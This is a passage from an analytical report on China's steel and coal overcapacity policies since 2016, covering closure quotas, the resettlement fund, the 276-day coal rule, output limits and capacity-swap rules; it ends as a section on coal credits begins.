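Provincial shares of the steel cut seem to have been based mainly on capacity. Hebei, which produced nearly a quarter of China's steel, had to make 14.22 Mt of the 45 Mt cut in 2016, or 32%, but over the three years to 2018 it removed 39 Mt, about a quarter of the national total. Hebei, Shandong and Jiangsu together had targets of 82 Mt, more than half of even the upper national target. Kawabata and Yin cite an analysis by Greenpeace and the Chinese steel consultancy Custeel, which found that planners had started from each province's capacity and ignored local demand, transport and efficiency.

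The central government gave its own firms an even simpler rule. China Daily (2016) reported in July that SASAC had asked 25 of them in steel and coal to cut capacity by 10% within two years, as an example to private firms. The national steel target was 9% to 13% of 2015 capacity and the original coal closures were about 9%, so the central firms had to cut roughly the same share as everyone else.

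Huaneng, one of China's biggest power companies, also owned coal mines and was considering cutting 9.14 Mt of coal capacity by the end of 2018, according to China Daily's *State-owned firms pledge more cuts to production capacity* (2017). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that all central state-owned firms together removed 10.19 Mt of steel capacity and 34.97 Mt of coal capacity in 2016. In 2017 they met their steel target of 5.95 Mt exactly (Xinhua's *China's central SOEs achieve 2017 steel, coal capacity cut goals* (2018)). This is what one would expect if the quota was simply the capacity of certain furnaces, though such an exact match would be suspicious for an energy target.

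Dividing the cut in proportion to capacity is quick and seems fair, but it takes the same fraction from a province with modern mills and strong demand as from one with old mills and few customers. The planners mostly left it to local officials to tell good plants from bad ones at the next stage, when they chose what to close.

### Which plants closed

Lian said that outdated plants had to close, advanced plants were exempt from cuts, and those in between would give up "a certain proportion".

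For steel, "outdated" mainly meant small. The rules required the closure of most blast furnaces of 400 cubic metres or less, and most converters and electric furnaces of 30 tonnes or less. Officials assumed that bigger equipment was more efficient and easier to fit with pollution controls. Hebei's governor said in March 2016 that the province would close 240 of its 400 steel factories by 2020, and that those with a capacity under 300,000 tonnes a year would be most affected, according to Steel Technology's *Hebei to Close 60 Percent of its Steel Mills by 2020* (2016).

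There weren't enough small furnaces to meet the target. From 2016 to 2018, more than 90% of the ironmaking capacity that Hebei retired came from blast furnaces above the 400 cubic metre cutoff, and all the steelmaking capacity came from converters above the 30 tonne cutoff. Qianxi, a county in Hebei, had no illegal equipment but still had to close 700,000 tonnes of capacity, so it closed equipment belonging to a local company, Jinxi Steel.

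Officials had no clear rule for choosing between legal plants once they had to go beyond the size limits. Kawabata and Yin conclude that local governments and firms decided these closures by bargaining. A mill's chances could depend on its standing with the city government as well as on the quality of its furnaces, and every firm had a reason to argue that other firms' mills were older or dirtier.

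MIIT's 2016 plan also called for a firm to stop production if its own capital fell below 40% of its assets. MIIT could hardly have applied this test literally without shutting down much of the industry, since own capital in 2015 averaged about 32% of assets at the larger steel firms and 28% at state-owned ones.

In coal, officials began with mines in 13 categories that the safety authorities considered outdated, and with mines inside nature reserves, scenic areas and drinking-water protection areas, as the State Council's *Coal capacity guideline issued* (2016) explains. Later the NDRC set size limits that varied by region. For 2019 it wanted provinces to close most mines below these capacities:

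| Region | Mines to close, by yearly capacity |
|---|---|
| Shanxi, Shaanxi, Inner Mongolia and Ningxia | under 300,000 tonnes |
| Eleven others, including Hebei, Shandong and Henan | under 150,000 tonnes |
| Everywhere else | 90,000 tonnes or less |

Provinces could temporarily keep a small mine if it met the safety and environmental standards and supplied people in forests or remote mountains. The NDRC did not explain the regional limits, but a single limit of 300,000 tonnes would probably have closed most of the mines in places that never had large ones. The coal rules allowed more for local conditions than the steel rules did.

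### The 100 billion yuan fund

The central government set up a fund of 100 billion yuan (about $14.4 billion) to help pay for the closures, mainly for resettling workers, and asked provinces to set up similar funds. Premier Li Keqiang insisted that firms move redundant workers to other jobs instead of laying them off, according to the State Council's *Premier Li’s instructions on cutting overcapacity* (2017).

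At least 80% of the money was for basic awards. The Ministry of Finance divided the provinces' awards according to the capacity each had to close, the number of workers it had to resettle, and how difficult its circumstances were. By late May 2016 it had paid the provinces 27.6 billion yuan (韩 and 申, 2016). Central firms received separate awards based on the closures SASAC had assigned them. In August, Lian put the total paid to provinces and firms at 30.7 billion yuan, which suggests that central firms received about 3 billion, or a tenth.

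The remaining money, up to 20 billion yuan, was for places that did more than they had to. After checking the year's closures, the ministry would add a bonus in proportion to the basic award. Lian summed up the principle as more money for those who cut more and earlier, and less for those who fell behind.

Nine provinces qualified for a bonus for their 2016 capacity cuts, according to China Daily's *Nine capacity cut champs to be rewarded* (2017). Shanxi, one of the two biggest coal producers, qualified for its coal cuts, as did Shaanxi, Shandong, Henan and Chongqing. Zhejiang, Jiangxi, Guangdong and Fujian qualified for their steel cuts, though none of them was among the three provinces with the largest steel targets.

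Rewarding provinces for exceeding their targets has a weakness, because a small target in a rich province is much easier to exceed. Zhejiang planned to cut 2 Mt of steel capacity by the end of 2020, and its economy was growing by 8% a year, so laid-off steelworkers could find other work. Jilin, whose economy was growing by 2.4%, had to cut 0.8 Mt in 2017 alone. An analyst at the national coal association told China Daily that poorer regions needed more central money than they had received the year before. The basic award's allowance for hardship partly met this need, but the bonus favoured richer provinces.

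The trade news service SteelOrbis reported in *State Council* (2017) that officials resettled 700,000 steel and coal workers in 2016. If most of the 30.7 billion yuan went to them, it came to about 44,000 yuan each. In Hebei, the government used 468 million yuan of awards to resettle 11,061 workers, a similar amount at about 42,000 yuan each.

Workers could count as "resettled" without getting a new job. Guizhou's finance department allowed firms to spend money from the fund on social insurance and living allowances for workers who had retired early, severance pay, unpaid wages, and insurance contributions for staff who had moved to other posts in the same firm. Under its rules, the money was to go mainly to workers at state-owned firms, although private firms that met the conditions could also receive some.

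The fund did not cover everything. In June 2020 the NDRC and five other agencies told provinces to deal with leftover problems, including laid-off workers who still needed help and gaps in early-retirement funding. The agencies also wanted a larger share of the money to go to firms with the most workers to resettle and the greatest difficulties.

### The official totals and the idle plants

By the end of 2018, China had removed more than 150 Mt of steel capacity and 810 Mt of coal capacity, meeting both national targets two years early. The NDRC's *关于做好 2019 年重点领域化解过剩产能工作的通知* (2019) announced these totals but also set new deadlines for provinces and central firms that had not yet met their own targets. Others had exceeded theirs by enough to make up the difference. Some provinces were still behind in mid-2020.

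Custeel reviewed provincial documents and surveyed the industry for Greenpeace East Asia (2017), and found that almost three-quarters of the steel capacity closed in 2016 was already idle. Of 24 provinces and cities that had to cut steel capacity, 14 closed only idle plants, according to Dialogue Earth.

According to Custeel figures reported in Recycling International's *China’s steelmaking capacity ‘increased’ in 2016*, China cut 85 Mt of capacity that year, but only 23 Mt of it had been operating. Steelmakers also restarted 54 Mt of idle capacity and added 12 Mt of new capacity. Custeel concluded that, despite record closures, operating capacity had risen by 36.5 Mt.

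The restarts and additions minus the closures come to 43 Mt, not 36.5 Mt, and in March 2017 Greenpeace posted a notice that it and Custeel were checking the figures and would correct any errors. The total of 85 Mt is also well above the official 65 Mt, possibly because it includes induction furnaces, which some provinces reported as cuts before the central government ruled that they didn't count. Tan (2017), writing for S&P Global, gives a lower estimate of idle plant, about 30 Mt out of more than 80 Mt.

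So between three-eighths and three-quarters of the capacity cut in 2016 was already idle. Hebei's results are consistent with either estimate. Kallanish's *Hebei province sets steel capacity control targets* (2017) reports that the province removed 14 Mt of steelmaking capacity in 2016, much of it inactive, while its output rose 2.3% to 193 Mt.

This was within the rules, since the target was for capacity and not output. Closing an idle furnace can be useful because it stops the owner from restarting it when prices rise, as owners did in 2016. But 323 Mt of steel capacity was idle at the start, so the industry could in principle have met the whole target without cutting output. The coal industry had even more room to do this, since the 810 Mt of capacity it closed was less than half the gap between its capacity and output in 2015.

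### How much steel capacity really went

Kawabata and Yin checked the reported steel cuts against the official figures for total capacity. If every reported cut was a net reduction, capacity at the end of 2018 should have been 972 Mt. The National Bureau of Statistics put it at 1,027 Mt.

| Million tonnes | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cut during the year | | 65 | 55 | 35 |
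| Capacity that should have remained | 1,127 | 1,062 | 1,007 | 972 |
| Official capacity | 1,127 | 1,073 | 1,037 | 1,027 |
| **Difference** | **0** | **11** | **30** | **55** |
| Crude steel output | 804 | 808 | 871 | 928 |
| Output as a share of official capacity | 71% | 75% | 84% | 90% |

Most of the extra 55 Mt seems to have been at smaller, largely private firms outside the China Iron and Steel Association. Members' capacity fell by 148 Mt over the three years, while non-members' capacity rose by 48 Mt despite a State Council ban on new capacity. Statisticians also raised their figure for 2017 output by 39 Mt, all of it from non-members.

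The size of the real cut depends on when those plants appeared. If firms built them after 2015, capacity fell by only 100 Mt. If they had been running all along without officials knowing, capacity in 2015 was actually 1,182 Mt and fell by the full 155 Mt. Kawabata and Yin settle on 100 Mt for the capacity in official statistics, but allow that some of the plants may already have existed. Either way, the ministries had divided the cut among the provinces without an accurate count of existing capacity.

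The share of steel capacity in use rose from 71% in 2015 to 90% in 2018, above the government's goal of 80%. Most of the rise came from higher output. If mills had made the same amount of steel in 2018 as in 2015, they would have used 78% of the remaining capacity, so the closures account for about 7 of the 19 percentage points.

MIIT had expected crude steel output of 750 to 800 Mt in 2020. China actually made more than 1 billion tonnes that year, a record at the time. There are several reasons why output could rise so far after such large cuts:

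- Domestic demand recovered. MIIT had forecast consumption of 650 to 700 Mt in 2020, and by 2018 it was already 871 Mt.
- Many of the closed plants had produced little or nothing, and the remaining ones had plenty of spare capacity.
- Some of the growth was only on paper. Induction furnaces had made an estimated 88 Mt in 2015 that the official output figures left out, and when the government banned them in 2017, recorded mills could take over their customers. If that estimate is right, true output rose by less than 40 Mt between 2015 and 2018, not by 124 Mt.
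- New furnaces were often more productive than the ones they replaced, as the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air explains in CREA's *Can China’s new steel capacity rules accelerate its green transition?*.

The capacity figures had become doubtful by 2019, when mills appeared to be running at more than 100% of capacity over the first nine months. That November, the NDRC, MIIT and the statistics bureau ordered provinces to report every steel firm's capacity and output again.

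The programme still had some value. Steel exports fell by more than a third between 2015 and 2018, profits returned, and the industry had less unused plant to restart in the next boom.

### Who bore the cost

The State Council's rules did not distinguish between state-owned and private firms, but the results for the two groups differed greatly. Kawabata and Yin compare them:

| | State-owned, 2015 | State-owned, 2018 | Private, 2015 | Private, 2018 |
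|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steel firms | 389 | 312 | 6,243 | 3,228 |
| Profit as a share of sales | −4.9% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| Debts as a share of assets | 72.0% | 64.1% | 61.3% | 61.8% |

The number of private firms fell by almost half, while the number of state-owned firms fell by a fifth. These counts include many companies that only roll or process steel, so they are a poor measure of furnace closures. A more direct measure is Custeel's calculation that private firms accounted for 60% of the steel capacity removed in 2016 and 80% in 2017, although they made just over half of the country's steel.

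SASAC's director put the state-owned share of the 2016 steel cut much higher, at 80%, according to Yicai Global's *China's Central SOEs Have Overachieved in Effort to Reduce Excess Capacity*. Different totals could explain part of the conflict. If Custeel applied its percentage to 85 Mt and SASAC counted the official 65 Mt, state-owned firms would have closed 34 Mt, still only about half of the official cut. SASAC also had an interest in presenting its firms as an example to others. The evidence for 2016 is mixed, so the case that private firms bore most of the closures depends more on the evidence from 2017.

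Size limits were likely to hit private firms harder, because those firms tended to own the smaller furnaces. Yet private firms as a group made money in 2015, while state-owned firms lost it. Kawabata and Yin object that the programme could not ensure that the better firms survived, since a badly run company can own a large furnace.

The State Council wanted to deal with "zombie" firms, which survived only on bank loans and government support, and many of which were large and state-owned. But governments usually rescued these firms and kept their furnaces. Bohai Steel, owned by the city of Tianjin, defaulted in 2016 with debts that eventually came to 287 billion yuan, of which its steel business owed 165 billion. In a 2019 settlement, creditors exchanged 131 billion yuan of debt for shares valued at 42 billion, and a private steelmaker, Delong, put up 16 billion in cash and took over. Most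 of the losses fell on the creditors. The mills mostly kept running, and with the debts settled, some that had stopped could restart.

Private steelmakers as a group still increased their share of national output, from 54% in 2015 to 59% in 2018, partly because they owned many of the plants that officials had failed to count.

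## Limits on running time and annual output

Closing coal mines took months of bargaining over which ones to close. The State Council's coal order of February 2016 also included a much faster measure. It required officials to recalculate every mine's capacity based on at most 276 working days a year, according to the International Energy Agency's *Opinions of the State Council on Resolving Overcapacity in the Coal Industry*. Mines could previously work 330 days.

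### The same cut for every mine

Dividing 276 by 330 gives 0.836, so each mine lost 16.4% of its rated capacity. A mine rated at 1 million tonnes a year could now produce only 836,000 tonnes with the same shafts, machines and miners.

According to China Daily, mines could have dug roughly 600 Mt of coal a year in the 54 lost days. In *Unintended consequences of China's coal capacity cut policy*, Shi, Rioux and Galkin (2018) estimated from a survey of coal firms that closing 290 Mt of capacity in 2016 reduced supply by only about 125 Mt, or 43% of the capacity closed. On these figures, the limit on working days removed nearly five times as much coal as the closures did.

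Officials could impose the limit quickly because they already had a rating for every mine and only had to multiply it by 0.836. They did not have to rank mines, value them or find new jobs for whole workforces. Four ministries ordered all mines to comply except those that produced certain types of coal or had special safety requirements, according to Global Times' *Coal enterprises told to reduce production days*.

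A uniform cut reduces every mine's output by the same percentage, whatever its production costs. Suppose one mine produces coal for 200 yuan a tonne and another for 400, and each is rated at 1 Mt a year. Cutting both by 16.4% removes about 327,000 tonnes a year. Taking all of that from the expensive mine would save about 33 million yuan a year more in mining costs than the uniform cut. The rule also generally took as many days from a mine with a clean safety record as from a dangerous one.

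In practice the cut was uneven, because officials watched some mines more closely than others. Mu, Qiu and Yang (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Reducing Coal Production in China*, compared output before and after each province began applying the policy. Their estimates imply that in Shanxi and Inner Mongolia, the two largest producers, output fell by about 25% at the biggest state-owned mines and by about 13% at the other mines.

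### From glut to shortage in nine months

At the start of 2016, coal sold for 371 yuan a tonne at the ports around the Bohai Sea, which ship much of northern China's coal. *An Analysis of Coal Price Trends in China* (Wu, Qin and Ren, 2016) reports this figure, from the region's benchmark index. Shi and colleagues cite a survey of 265 mines in Shanxi, Shaanxi and Inner Mongolia, which found that only 10 could sell to those ports at a profit that January.

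Coal prices began to recover in February, before any province had applied the new limit, so the limit can't have been the only cause. Shanxi began applying it in April, and Shaanxi and Inner Mongolia followed by June. Platts (2016) reported that China mined 277.5 Mt in June, 16.6% less than a year earlier. That is almost exactly the cut the rule called for, but partly by luck, since closures and weak demand also reduced output.

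Coal prices shot up in July. The summer was hot and dry, so people used more electricity while dams produced less. Hydropower output had grown by 4% in the first half of the year, but in September it was 12.8% lower than a year before, and coal-fired power stations had to make up the shortfall. Floods also damaged railways. Over the first nine months, coal output fell by 290 Mt and consumption by only 68 Mt, according to Wu and colleagues. Buyers covered the gap from stockpiles and imports, and China overtook India to become the world's largest coal importer again, according to Ifri's *The Steam Coal Market in 2016*.

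In September the NDRC tried to relax the limit by stages without giving it up. It tied extra output to the Bohai benchmark:

| If the price rose above | Mines allowed to produce more | Extra output per day | Until the price fell below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 yuan | 53 | 0.2 Mt | |
| 480 yuan | 66 | 0.3 Mt | 470 yuan |
| 500 yuan | 74 | 0.5 Mt | 490 yuan |

The first stage required the price to stay at that level for two weeks, according to SteelOrbis' *China's NDRC not to alter 276-day annual operating limit on coal mines*. The two-week wait suited a slow rise, but the price passed all three thresholds before the extra coal could have much effect. The amounts were also too small, since the limit on working days had removed about 1.6 Mt a day and even the highest stage returned less than a third of that.

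On 19 October the benchmark reached 577 yuan, 55.5% above its January level. International prices had risen more. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Production of Iron Ore and Coal in China* (2016) reported that thermal coal, which power stations burn, had risen 111% from its low early in the year. Coking coal, used in steelmaking, had more than tripled.

On 17 November, the NDRC allowed every mine that met safety standards to work 330 days again until the heating season ended in March, according to Caixin's *Mining Restrictions Eased to Prevent Winter Coal Price Surge* (2016). Some accounts date the end of the rule to October, when officials had already exempted selected producers. Output was slower to recover. Shanxi's was still 9.4% lower in November than a year before, and 15.2% lower over the first eleven months as a whole (Xinhua's *Shanxi coal output down 15.2% in Jan-Nov* (2016)).

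National output fell by 9% over the whole year, to 3.41 billion tonnes. The NDRC did not formally abandon the rule. Lian Weiliang, its deputy head, told China Daily that 276 days remained the standard, but that the government could easily lift the limit temporarily when demand rose.

### How much the rule raised prices, and who gained

Wu and colleagues blamed the price rise mainly on government policy. Their institute's rule of thumb was that prices rise by 66 yuan for every 100 Mt taken out of supply and fall by 94 yuan for every 100 Mt taken out of demand. This rule gives a rise of about 127 yuan for the first nine months of 2016, but the actual rise by October was 206 yuan. The institute also mentions hoarding and transport problems, which could explain some of the difference.

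Shi and colleagues used a model of China's mines, railways and ports to separate the effect of the limit on working days from that of the closures. Compared with a year without either measure, closures alone raised the average coal price by 11% and the limit alone raised it by 65%. With both in force and every mine obeying, the price rose by 138% and the country ran short of coal. That didn't happen in reality, so either many mines disobeyed or the official capacity figures were wrong, and probably both. Shi and colleagues also assumed that users would buy the same amount of energy at any price and replace the missing coal with expensive fuel oil, which exaggerates the price effect. The results are therefore less reliable on the exact size of the increase than on the finding that the limit raised the price far more than the closures did.

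The 2025 study by Mu and colleagues used monthly shipments and prices instead, and accounted for how buyers responded. It found that the 2016 policy as a whole cut the quantity of coal sold by 20.1% and raised prices by 15%. This price effect is smaller mostly because buyers could stop buying and use up their stocks. Coal consumption fell by only 4.6% in the second half of the year. By the study's estimate, the policy cost the economy 97 billion yuan after counting the mines' gains, and saved about 18 billion yuan in health costs from air pollution. A single national tax on coal that cut sales by the same amount would have caused only 36% of the economic loss, because the mines with the highest production costs would have cut output first.

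Mining companies had good reason to accept the limit. *The Chinese coal industry*, by the consultancy CRU, estimated that the limit raised costs at a sample of mines by 9% on average, because the mines spread their fixed costs over fewer tonnes, but prices rose by up to 30% over the same period. *Winners and Losers* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared listed coal companies with listed firms in industries largely unrelated to coal. After 2016 the coal companies' revenue and profits rose, while their debts, employment and total wages fell. The study can't separate the effects of the limit from those of the closures, but both reduced the supply of coal, and scarcity probably explains the higher profits.

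The gains and losses also differed by region. In the 2025 study by Mu and colleagues, Shaanxi, which sells a lot of coal, gained more than 7 billion yuan, and Hebei, which buys a lot, lost 24 billion. A provincial government with expensive coal and local factories to protect had little reason to enforce the rule. Shi and colleagues report that Guizhou even subsidised local coal production and imports from other provinces in December 2016.

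Strict control of production lasted beyond the 276-day rule. Mu, Qiu and Yang (2026), in *Prices vs. Production Restrictions*, estimate that without the closures and output controls, China would have mined over 600 Mt more coal in 2017, at a price at least 128 yuan a tonne lower. They also estimate that, with the same total output, the mines would have gained up to 346 billion yuan if production had shifted to the cheaper mines within each province, and 441 billion if it had also shifted between provinces. So most of the waste came from how the cuts were divided among mines within each province, rather than among provinces.

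### Steel output no higher than last year

The government had to relax its limit on coal within months because of high prices. A limit on steel output, introduced when demand was about to fall, lasted much longer. After record production in 2020, the NDRC and MIIT told the steel industry that its 2021 output must not exceed the 2020 level, and provinces had to make their mills comply.

Such a limit is a form of grandfathering, since each producer's allowance is what it made the year before. It needs no formula and no judgement about which mills are best. But a mill that had a bad year gets a low allowance the next year, and a mill that expects another limit has a reason to produce as much as possible now. An efficient mill with new customers can't expand unless the province cuts another mill's allowance.

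An annual limit also has little effect until late in the year. If a mill is limited to last year's output of 10 Mt and makes 5.6 Mt in the first six months, it has 4.4 Mt left. It must cut output by more than a fifth from the first half, whatever its customers need. Energy targets caused this problem in 2010 and 2021, but capacity targets don't.

National steel output stopped growing, falling from about 1.06 billion tonnes in 2020 to 1.03 billion in 2021, about 1.02 billion in 2022 and 2023, and just over 1 billion in 2024. The limits helped end years of growth in 2021, although power shortages also stopped mills that autumn. Their effect in later years is less clear because the property slump was reducing demand anyway.

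In September 2025, MIIT and four other agencies published a work plan for steel covering 2025 and 2026. It set a target of about 4% annual growth in the industry's value added and banned new capacity, according to MNI's *China Sets 4% Steel Growth Goal, Bans New Capacity*. The plan also said that output cuts would continue. If output fell by 4% in a year, steelmakers would have to raise value added per tonne by more than 8% to meet the growth target.

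The plan also moved away from treating all mills alike. The government would grade steelmakers and tie output controls, taxes and finance to the grades, so that resources went to the stronger firms. S&P's Chinese ratings company (2025), in *稳增长工作方案出台，钢铁行业会好转吗？*, expected small, dirty or high-cost mills to suffer most, and the output cuts to be gradual and milder than the closures that began in 2016.

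Output fell by 2.8% in the first eight months of 2025. For the whole year it fell by 4.3%, to 961 Mt, according to the OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects*. The drop in the last four months must therefore have been around 7%. A tighter government limit in the autumn could explain this, but so could weaker demand. Chinese demand for steel fell by 6.9% over the year, or about 62 Mt, while output fell by only 43 Mt. Mills sent much of the difference abroad, and exports rose by 13.8% to a record 131 Mt.

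So the limit did not stop China's mills from making far more steel than the country used. The industry's profits did recover, and were higher in the first eight months of 2025 than in any of the three previous full years. For 2026, the second year of the plan, the OECD projected output of 958 Mt, almost the same as in 2025, and a further 0.6% fall in demand.

### Coal mines that exceed their rating

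Coal mines already have a permanent limit on output, their approved capacity. In the 2016–2018 period that Mu and colleagues studied, a mine was not supposed to produce more than its approved capacity in a year. In any one month, it could produce up to 10% more than a twelfth of that capacity.

Many mines ignored this. In the data behind the 2025 study, 28% of monthly provincial totals exceeded approved capacity before April 2016, and 20% did afterwards. Because a provincial total also includes mines that stayed within their limits, the share of individual mines that exceeded theirs at some point was probably higher.

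In July 2025, after coal prices had fallen to their lowest in about four years, the National Energy Administration ordered eight large producing provinces to check their mines. Inspectors were to look for any mine that had produced more than its annual rating in 2024, or more than 10% of that rating in any single month of the first half of 2025. A mine found to have done either had to stop and correct the problem.

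A mine rated at 1.2 Mt a year would produce 100,000 tonnes a month at an even pace. The older monthly ceiling would have been 110,000 tonnes, and the 2025 threshold was 120,000. The checks therefore allowed for seasonal peaks and targeted mines producing well over their limits.

National coal output in July was 3.8% lower than a year before, and the price at northern ports rose from a little over 600 yuan a tonne in June to about 700 in late August. Heavy rain also interrupted mining that summer, so the checks explain only part of these changes. The effect was much milder than in 2016. A mine that kept within its rating did not have to cut output, whereas the 276-day rule had lowered every mine's rating at once.

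### How the three limits compare

| | 276-day rule | Annual steel limit | Checks on coal mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Large cuts within about four months | Little effect until late in the year | Effects within weeks |
| **Information needed** | Existing ratings and days worked | Reliable output figures for two years | Existing ratings and monthly output |
| **Ease of reversal** | A single notice, though output took months to recover | Officials can drop or change it each year | Officials can stop checking or raise ratings |
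| **Effect on efficient producers** | They lose at least the same share as others | They can't grow unless others shrink | None, unless their rating is too low |

The checks seem the best of the three for efficient producers, but they depend on sensible ratings. Officials approved changes to mine capacity every six months, so a mine that installed better equipment could temporarily be held to an outdated limit. The checks also can't reduce output below total rated capacity, which in 2015 was far more than the country needed. A government that wants a deep cut has to lower the ratings, as the State Council did in 2016.

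The 276-day rule was safer to try because it was easy to reverse, but Shi and colleagues argue that the jump in prices undermined the effort to eliminate inefficient mines. By 2017 the government was approving new mines and legalising 400 to 500 Mt of capacity that firms had built without permission. Forecasters expected total coal capacity to rise by 200 Mt that year despite the closures.

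## Capacity swaps: retiring old plant and mines to earn the right to build

The State Council banned new steel capacity in 2016 but left an exception for capacity swaps, in which a firm usually has to retire more capacity than it builds. MIIT had introduced swaps in 2014, after the State Council reported that steelmakers were using only 72% of their capacity at the end of 2012 and that firms were planning or building more plants. The 2014 rules also covered cement, aluminium and flat glass.

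A swap requires closures only when a firm wants to build, so total capacity shrinks only as fast as firms choose to replace their plant.

### One swap from start to finish

A hypothetical steelmaker owns two blast furnaces of 1,000 cubic metres each, which make iron, and two 80-tonne converters, which turn the iron into steel. It wants to replace them with one larger furnace and one larger converter. Under the measures that MIIT issued in May 2026, it would go through these steps:

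1. The firm shows that its old plant is eligible. Each furnace must be on the filed equipment list of 2016, or the firm must have built it legally since then. Plant that the firm had to close under the 2016 programme, or received award money for closing, earns no credit.
2. Officials convert the equipment into tonnes. Old furnaces on the list count at the capacity recorded there. If the list gives only a total for the whole works, officials divide it among the furnaces in proportion to their size ratings. New furnaces count at the rating in MIIT's conversion table.
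3. The firm applies the swap ratio, separately for ironmaking and steelmaking.
4. It writes a plan that names every furnace on both sides, with dates for building and dismantling. It may not leave any of the old capacity "to be determined".
5. The province where the new plant will stand checks the plan and posts it online for at least 15 working days. If anyone objects, the province has to respond publicly before it confirms the plan. When the old plant is in another province, that province first checks and posts the transfer. Central firms do this for their own subsidiaries, with SASAC's confirmation.
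6. The firm registers the project, passes the energy, carbon and environmental reviews, and starts building within 24 months. Otherwise the province cancels the plan.
7. Before the new plant starts up, officials see to it that the firm has dismantled the old one beyond repair and that the new furnaces match the plan.

If the list credits each old furnace and converter with 1.00 Mt a year, as MIIT's table does, the largest single replacements are:

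| | Old plant | New plant at 1.25:1 | New plant at 1.5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated capacity, for iron and for steel | 2.00 Mt | 1.60 Mt | 1.33 Mt |
| Blast furnaces | two of 1,000 m³ | one of 1,870 m³ | one of 1,500 m³ |
| Converters | two of 80 tonnes | one of 150 tonnes | one of 110 tonnes |

At a swap ratio of 1.25:1, rated ironmaking capacity falls by a fifth, but furnace volume falls by only 6.5%, because MIIT rates large furnaces at fewer tonnes per cubic metre. In its table, the annual rating drops from about 1,190 tonnes per cubic metre for a 420 m³ furnace to about 800 for a 5,800 m³ one. Actual capacity falls by a fifth only if large furnaces do make that much less iron for their size, and if the owner gets as much from each cubic metre as before, it falls by just 6.5%.

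The same thing happened in a real swap in Henan. Pingdingshan's city government reported in 2019 that one furnace of 1,350 m³, rated at 1.22 Mt, had replaced two of 420 m³ and one of 580 m³. By MIIT's table, the three old furnaces had a capacity of 1.68 Mt, so the swap ratio was about 1.38:1. Rated capacity fell by 27%, but total furnace volume fell by 5%.

### How the terms changed

MIIT has rewritten the rules several times since 2014, making them stricter each time. The 2014 ratios come from CREA, and the later ones from the texts of the 2017, 2021 and 2026 measures.

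| Rules | Ratio in air-pollution control regions | Ratio elsewhere | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.25:1 | 1:1 | |
| 2017 (in force from January 2018) | 1.25:1 | Any reduction | Filed list decides eligibility; equal swaps for some electric furnaces |
| 2021 | 1.5:1 | 1.25:1 | After a merger, 1.25:1 in the control regions and 1.1:1 elsewhere |
| 2026 | 1.5:1 | 1.5:1 | 1.25:1 after a merger; plans expire; trading between firms ends in 2028 |

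The control regions in the 2017 rules included Beijing, Hebei and the Yangtze delta, and MIIT added many northern cities in 2021. The equal swaps were meant to encourage electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap and burn far less coal than blast furnaces.

MIIT's conversion table changed too. In 2014, a 100-tonne converter counted as 1.30 Mt a year and a 100-tonne electric furnace as 1.00 Mt. By 2017, they counted as 1.15 and 0.75 Mt. MIIT noted that year that the table was only for calculating swap ratios and did not certify how much a furnace could produce. Since 2021, old plant from the filed list has counted at its listed capacity, while the table still sets the rating of its replacement. If the list overstates an old plant's capacity, the new furnace can therefore be larger.

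On 24 January 2020 the government stopped accepting new swap plans, a suspension that lasted 16 months. Shen and Myllyvirta (2023) report in *China's steel sector invests USD 100 billion in coal-based steel plants* that some mills had been expanding under the guise of swaps. Mysteel's *China issues revised steel 'capacity swap' guidance draft* also attributes the suspension to irregularities.

When MIIT published the new ratios in May 2021, it conceded that the 2017 ratio had been "a bit low" to hold back steel output, according to Fastmarkets' *China's stricter steel capacity swap ratios to cool overheated raw materials markets*. Argus' *China readies revamped steel capacity swap policy* (2021) reported that traders had doubts about enforcement and about whether smaller but more efficient plants would make any less steel.

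MIIT suspended swaps again from 23 August 2024, this time for almost 21 months. It warned that it would treat any province that posted a new plan as having added illegal capacity, according to SMM's *How did the blast furnace capacity change* (2024).

The suspensions caused problems of their own. Ling, in *Pause on steel projects shows challenges of China's green transition*, describes how the first suspension left some mills unable to replace equipment in time to meet tight air pollution deadlines. The second also stopped firms from switching to electric furnaces.

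### Buying and selling the right to build

A firm that wanted to build but did not have enough old plant to retire could get capacity credit from another firm. Under the 2021 measures, an owner could split a furnace's capacity between at most two buyers, and only if necessary.

A plan posted by Guizhou's industry department shows how finely firms could divide capacity. The steelmaker Juxin wanted a 70-tonne electric furnace rated at 500,000 tonnes, but its two old furnaces counted for only 490,000. It added 15,000 tonnes from two furnaces belonging to another company, Hexing, which used the remaining 505,000 tonnes for its own new plant. Juxin's ratio of old to new capacity was therefore 1.01:1, which was enough because the old and new furnaces were all electric.

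Sellers did not need to be running a steelworks. Under the 2021 measures, a "zombie" firm's capacity could count towards a swap only after the firm had been restructured or liquidated, so the creditors of a failed mill could hope to recover some of their money by selling its capacity.

Prices per tonne are hard to establish. Buyers and sellers signed private contracts, and the public notices MIIT required list the equipment and its rated capacity but have no field for the price. Some buyers evidently paid in advance. In its 2026 measures, MIIT agreed to honour certain contracts signed before the 2024 suspension if the buyer had already paid at least 20%, even where no province had posted a plan.

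The ratio's effect on costs is easier to see. If old capacity sold for a hypothetical 500 yuan a tonne, a firm with nothing to retire would pay 625 million yuan for the credit to build a 1 Mt furnace at 1.25:1, and 750 million at 1.5:1. A stricter ratio works rather like a tax on new plant, except that the money goes to the owners of old plant.

Firms could also buy capacity from other provinces, within limits. A province that had missed its own target for total steel capacity could not take in any more. The 2026 measures also forbid moving capacity into a control region from outside, or from one control region to another, though capacity can cross provincial borders within the same region. A province loses jobs and tax revenue when a furnace's capacity moves elsewhere, and MIIT told local governments not to obstruct transfers.

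A buyer gets the right to the capacity but not to the energy needed to run it. If a furnace moves to another province, the receiving province must take the energy and carbon quota from existing users.

Many plants moved only a short distance, from a city centre to a suburb or industrial park. The distribution of steelmaking among provinces changed less. Hebei made about 24% of China's steel in 2016 and still made 21% in 2023. Sales of capacity to other provinces may explain part of that fall, but so may the output limits that began in 2021.

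### Coal credits

Coal had a parallel system from 2016, under which a company needed credit from capacity closing elsewhere to open a mine. The NDRC set out how the system should develop in a 2019 notice. The coal system differed from the steel system in several ways.

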